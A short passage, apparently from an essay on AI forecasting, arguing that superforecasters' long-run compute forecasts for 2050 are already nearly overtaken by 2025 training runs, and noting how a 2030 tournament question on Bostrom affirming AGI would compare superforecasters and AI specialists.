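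The defence fails for the compute forecasts, because the long-run forecasts extend the short-run ones. The superforecasters' medians for price and spending imply that the largest training run in 2050 will use about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Grok 4 was within a factor of 34 of that in 2025, and growth of 3.6-fold a year would close the gap in 2028. Growth may slow before then, but it would have to slow very sharply for the 2050 figure to be about right. Anyone who moved their forecast from Cotra's 2050 towards 2090 because of these inputs has good reason to move it back.

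More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI specialists gave it 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one, but otherwise it will barely distinguish the two groups, since both thought that outcome much more likely.
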